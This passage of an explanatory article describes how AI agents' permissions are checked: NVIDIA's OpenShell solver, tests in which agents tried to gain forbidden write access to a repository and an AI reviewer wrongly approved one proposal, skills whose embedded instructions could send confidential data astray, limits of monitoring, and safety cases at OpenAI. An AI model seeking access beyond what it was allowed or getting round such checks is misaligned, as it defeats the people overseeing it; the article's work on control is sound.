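Suppose the boundary lets an agent read from a code repository but not write to it. The agent asks for access to the repository's list of reported bugs, and the proposed rule specifies the address but not the type of request. The solver finds a request x that adds an entry to the list, which the rule allows but the boundary forbids. If the operator limits the rule to read requests, the solver returns "unsat", meaning the rule allows no action that the boundary forbids.

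According to NVIDIA, the check includes access that an agent gains through connected services. A proposal that looks harmless on its own can still exceed the boundary when combined with the access the agent already has. Using a fixed boundary also prevents many small extensions from adding up to one that nobody would have approved, which could happen if reviewers compared each proposal only with the previous permissions.

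NVIDIA tested the approach in ten 30-minute sessions and two lasting two hours, in which agents tried to obtain write access to a protected repository. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that an AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting permissions before they took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. The second check helped, but the proposal was malformed, so its rejection may be weak evidence of how the solver handles well-formed proposals.

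Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that NVIDIA claims "minimal overhead" for OpenShell on its own processors, though this claim is not a measurement. The solver needs to run only when permissions change, so it doesn't add time to every call. ShoreGuard, third-party software that offers similar queries, stops the solver after five seconds by default. Its documentation warns that the solver analyzes the permissions as written, not the agents that use them. For example, a proof that an agent can write only to one folder doesn't show that what it writes there will be sensible.

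### Packaged skills

Many agents also load packaged skills. A skill for expense reports might contain a script that adds up receipts, along with the instruction "send the finished report to the person who asked for it".

The script is ordinary code, so a static analyser could show that it never opens a network connection. That result would hold until someone changed the script or a library it uses. If the script is too complicated to analyse this way, an engine like Tether can run it in a disposable copy and check what it does, as with any other command.

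The instruction takes effect only when the model reads it, and its effect depends on everything else the model has read. If a colleague made the request, the report stays in the company. If a colleague forwarded a client's request, the model might send the report to either one. Testers can try the skill on many requests and count the mistakes, but no one can determine from the instruction alone where the report will go.

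The engine can still check the resulting call. The two-state rule blocks an outside message after a confidential read, whether the user, the skill or the model suggested it. A proof about the engine therefore covers even unreviewed skills, as long as they act only through calls that the engine checks. But the proof covers only the harms that the rules describe, and a skill could give bad advice about which expenses are tax-deductible without breaking any rule.

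### Harm that the rules cannot describe

An agent with permission to edit a program can introduce a fault into it. The engine allows the edit because both the edit and the file are permitted, but whether the edit is harmful depends on what the code means. Sistla and colleagues place 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other in this category, where judging an action requires understanding its content. They suggest adding a language model to classify such actions, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right.

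Long runs raise a similar problem, because every step can be acceptable even when the outcome is not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after failures that its earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI concluded that it has to ask of each run "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?", and it now monitors whole runs. A rule can cap a running total, such as an agent's spending in a day, but someone has to foresee the need for the rule.

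Rules that depend on earlier calls also fail if the log omits some of those calls, as happened with the salary search. Tether cannot follow background processes or database queries in detail. Its rules can forbid them altogether, but many legitimate tasks need a database.

As with failure detectors, false alarms outnumber real ones when harm is rare, and checking them takes time. If one task in a thousand is harmful, only about 2% of the alarms would be real at Tether's rates. Approving permissions also takes a lot of work. NVIDIA's experiment involved 416 decisions in nine hours of running time, or one every 78 seconds. A person could hardly keep up that pace, and a machine reviewer needs computing power. OpenAI estimates that its automated monitoring adds 20% to the computation it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*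 (2026). When an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Safety cases in place of proof

Developers of the largest models don't claim to have proved them safe. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible, and recommended safety cases instead. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, while the debate about using them for frontier AI is still new.

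A safety case for the office assistant might claim that salary data will not leave the company. One part of the argument would be that the engine blocks messages to anyone outside the company after a confidential read, which has been proved. Another would be that the labels cover every route by which salary data can reach the model, which requires an audit and tests. A third might be that someone looks at each alarm in time, which can be confirmed only from records. The missing label on the search tool would make the second part false, so the whole argument would fail even if the proof of the first part were sound.

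On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI asks developers to write a safety case before such training starts. Several senior managers review it, and any of them can veto the run. The training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

The evidence covers training the model to act as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge with each generation. Under the guidelines, developers should also keep unalterable records of agents' actions, which would help with incomplete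 logs. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to models already in use.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts that this would be enough but thinks that full implementation would go far beyond present practice. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had already introduced safety cases, and that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI's own staff carry out these reviews, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions. The company also uses several layers of protection in case one fails, and trains its most advanced models without live internet access.
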